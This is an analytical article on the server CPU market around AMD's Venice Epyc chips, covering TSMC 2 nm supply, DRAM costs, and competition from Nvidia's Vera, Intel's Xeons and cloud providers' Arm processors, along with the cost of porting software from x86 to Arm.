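Server CPUs were scarce before Venice arrived. In February 2026, Reuters reported that Intel and AMD had warned customers in China to expect waits of up to six months for some Intel processors and eight to ten weeks for some of AMD's. Intel's server CPU prices there had risen by more than 10 percent.

By November, investors doubted whether Intel could meet demand, and Intel's shares had fallen more than 30 percent in one day after a weak forecast. Some of AMD's gain in market share may therefore come from customers who couldn't get the Xeons they wanted. In August, TechRadar's *AMD quietly grabs record share in servers and laptops* had already described Intel as struggling to keep pace.

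Su said that AMD had secured the wafers, packaging and other parts it needed for its planned growth, but customers might buy more if AMD could make more. Wheatley's statement that AMD had no supply problems can therefore be true even though 东方财富网 reports that AMD's managers acknowledged demand was greater than supply. Su attributed the higher forecast for 2027 both to larger customer plans and to additional supply, which is consistent with this.

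TSMC's N2 capacity is one likely limit on the supply of Venice. At about 42 processors per wafer, half a million 9996s would take roughly 12,000 wafers. AMD shares N2 capacity with phone-chip designers, and its own MI455X GPUs also use 2 nm dies, so if N2 wafers run short, AMD may have to choose between CPUs and GPUs. TSMC doesn't disclose how much N2 capacity each customer gets, so outsiders can't tell how many Venice processors AMD will be able to make.

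Helios racks use both Venice processors and Instinct GPUs, so a shortage of either could delay the other. The GPUs need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked type of DRAM. Venice doesn't use HBM, but a shortage of it could still delay Helios racks and the Venice processors meant for them.

The shortage of ordinary DRAM affects every Venice server. Memory makers have shifted much of their capacity to AI hardware, which has raised prices and hurt PC sales so much that AMD expects the PC market to shrink by at least 10% in 2027. Demand for servers has held up better, but server buyers face the same memory prices.

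In Microsoft's HDv2 configuration, the two 9996 processors would cost $29,808 at list price. The server's 3.8 TB of DRAM would cost more than that at any price above about $7.80 per gigabyte, and contract prices for server modules were close to that level by the end of 2025. A rise of $1 per gigabyte would add $3,800 to the cost of the memory, more than the roughly $3,000 a buyer would save with a 10 percent discount on the processors.

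AMD's purchase of MEXT makes commercial sense at such prices, because software that halves the DRAM a server needs could save some customers more than a discount on the processor would.

### Nvidia's Vera

Nvidia began selling its Vera CPU in 2026. Vera has 88 Arm cores that Nvidia designed itself, called Olympus, and uses low-power LPDDR5X memory. Nvidia sells it on its own for CPU work and as the host processor in its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks.

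Vera's greatest advantage is its NVLink-C2C connection to Nvidia's GPUs, which carries up to 1.8 TB/s, or about 900 GB/s each way. That is seven times the peak of a 16-lane PCIe 6 link. NVLink-C2C also lets the CPU and GPU read each other's memory directly. A program that keeps moving data between them could gain far more from this connection than from extra cores.

An NVL72 rack also has more CPU capacity than a Helios rack. It has 36 Veras for 72 GPUs, or 3,168 CPU cores, compared with 1,728 in Helios. AMD's claimed 20 percent lead per core is too small to make up for this. A customer that wants to run agents' tools in the same rack as the GPUs might therefore prefer Nvidia's design. One that has separate CPU racks would care more about how much work each of them can do.

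Vera is weaker as a general replacement for existing servers. It has about a third as many cores as the 9996, and a company with x86 software would have to port it to Arm.

### Intel's current and future Xeons

Intel sells two kinds of large server CPU. The Xeon 6980P, launched in September 2024, has 128 full-sized cores with two threads each. The Xeon 6+ family, from 2026, has up to 288 smaller cores with one thread each, and Intel makes the core dies on its own 18A process.

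AMD rates the largest Xeon 6+ at 450 W in its comparisons, or 1.56 W per core, the same as the 400 W Venice. Intel therefore offers 32 more cores at the same power per core, which could appeal to companies that run small, separate and undemanding programs. Venice's cores are larger, so each should do more in programs that need heavy computation.

The best case for the full-sized Xeons is work that can use the AMX units in their cores. These units multiply small matrices directly, while Venice relies on its vector units. Nvidia has also chosen Xeons as hosts for some of its eight-GPU systems, so buyers of those systems cannot choose Venice.

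A company that already runs Intel's Xeons can add more without changing its software, spare parts or staff's habits. Moving to Epyc is much easier than moving to Arm, because Xeon and Epyc both run x86 programs. But administrators usually can't move a running virtual machine between Intel and AMD servers, so a mixed fleet takes more planning.

Intel's next full-sized design, codenamed Diamond Rapids, will have 16 memory channels, as Venice's SP7 models do. Intel has said that Coral Rapids, the generation after that, will bring back two threads per core. AMD's published comparisons don't include either chip, so a buyer deciding in 2027 may have to compare Venice with a much newer Xeon than the one in AMD's benchmarks.

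### The cloud companies' Arm chips

Three of the largest cloud companies design their own Arm processors. Amazon's Graviton5, announced in December 2025, has 192 cores. Microsoft's Cobalt 200, announced a month earlier, has 132. Google introduced its first Axion processor in 2024.

A cloud company can benefit from designing its own CPU even if the chip doesn't beat Venice in benchmarks. It pays the factory but not AMD's profit margin, and it can leave out features that its data centres don't need. It can pass some of the saving on to customers through lower rental prices. It also controls when the next model arrives.

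Unlike Graviton, Cobalt and Axion, Arm's 136-core AGI processor is available for businesses to buy for their own server rooms. Arm announced it in March 2026, with Meta as its first major customer. At 300 W, it may fit in racks that can't power or cool a 600 W Venice.

The cloud companies are both AMD's customers and its competitors. Microsoft offers machines that use its own Cobalt chips and is previewing HDv2, which runs on Venice. Turin is available in more than 540 types of cloud machine, so in-house Arm chips haven't removed the demand for x86. But those chips give the cloud companies a strong position in negotiations with AMD, because the companies can move some of their own services to Arm if Epyc becomes too expensive.

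### Moving software between x86 and Arm

An x86 program can't run directly on an Arm processor, because the two use different instructions. A company that has the source code can usually recompile the program for Arm. Code in Python or Java often runs unchanged if the libraries it uses have Arm versions. Commercial software is harder to move, because only its supplier can produce an Arm version.

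Some programs compile for Arm without errors but then behave differently. Suppose one thread writes a customer's order to memory and then sets a flag that tells another thread the order is ready. An x86 processor makes the two writes visible to other cores in that sequence. An Arm processor may let another core see the flag first, unless the program includes an instruction that enforces the sequence. Well-written code already does this, but code that doesn't can run without trouble on x86 and then fail on Arm. Programs with hand-written vector code also need new versions of that code to run at full speed.

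The cost of moving software from x86 to Arm is largely fixed, so it matters much less to a large company. Suppose the move takes two engineers six months, costs $200,000 and cuts the server bill by 20 percent. A business that spends $300,000 a year on servers would need more than three years to recover the cost. One that spends $30 million would recover it in under two weeks. Google reported in 2025 that it had prepared about 30,000 of its applications to run on both x86 and Arm. AI coding tools are making such work cheaper, which weakens one of Venice's advantages over Vera and the cloud companies' chips.

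Agents' tools are fairly easy to move to Arm, since most already have Arm versions, but the customer's own software can be an obstacle. An agent fixing a program that a company sells only for x86 needs to test the result on an x86 processor.
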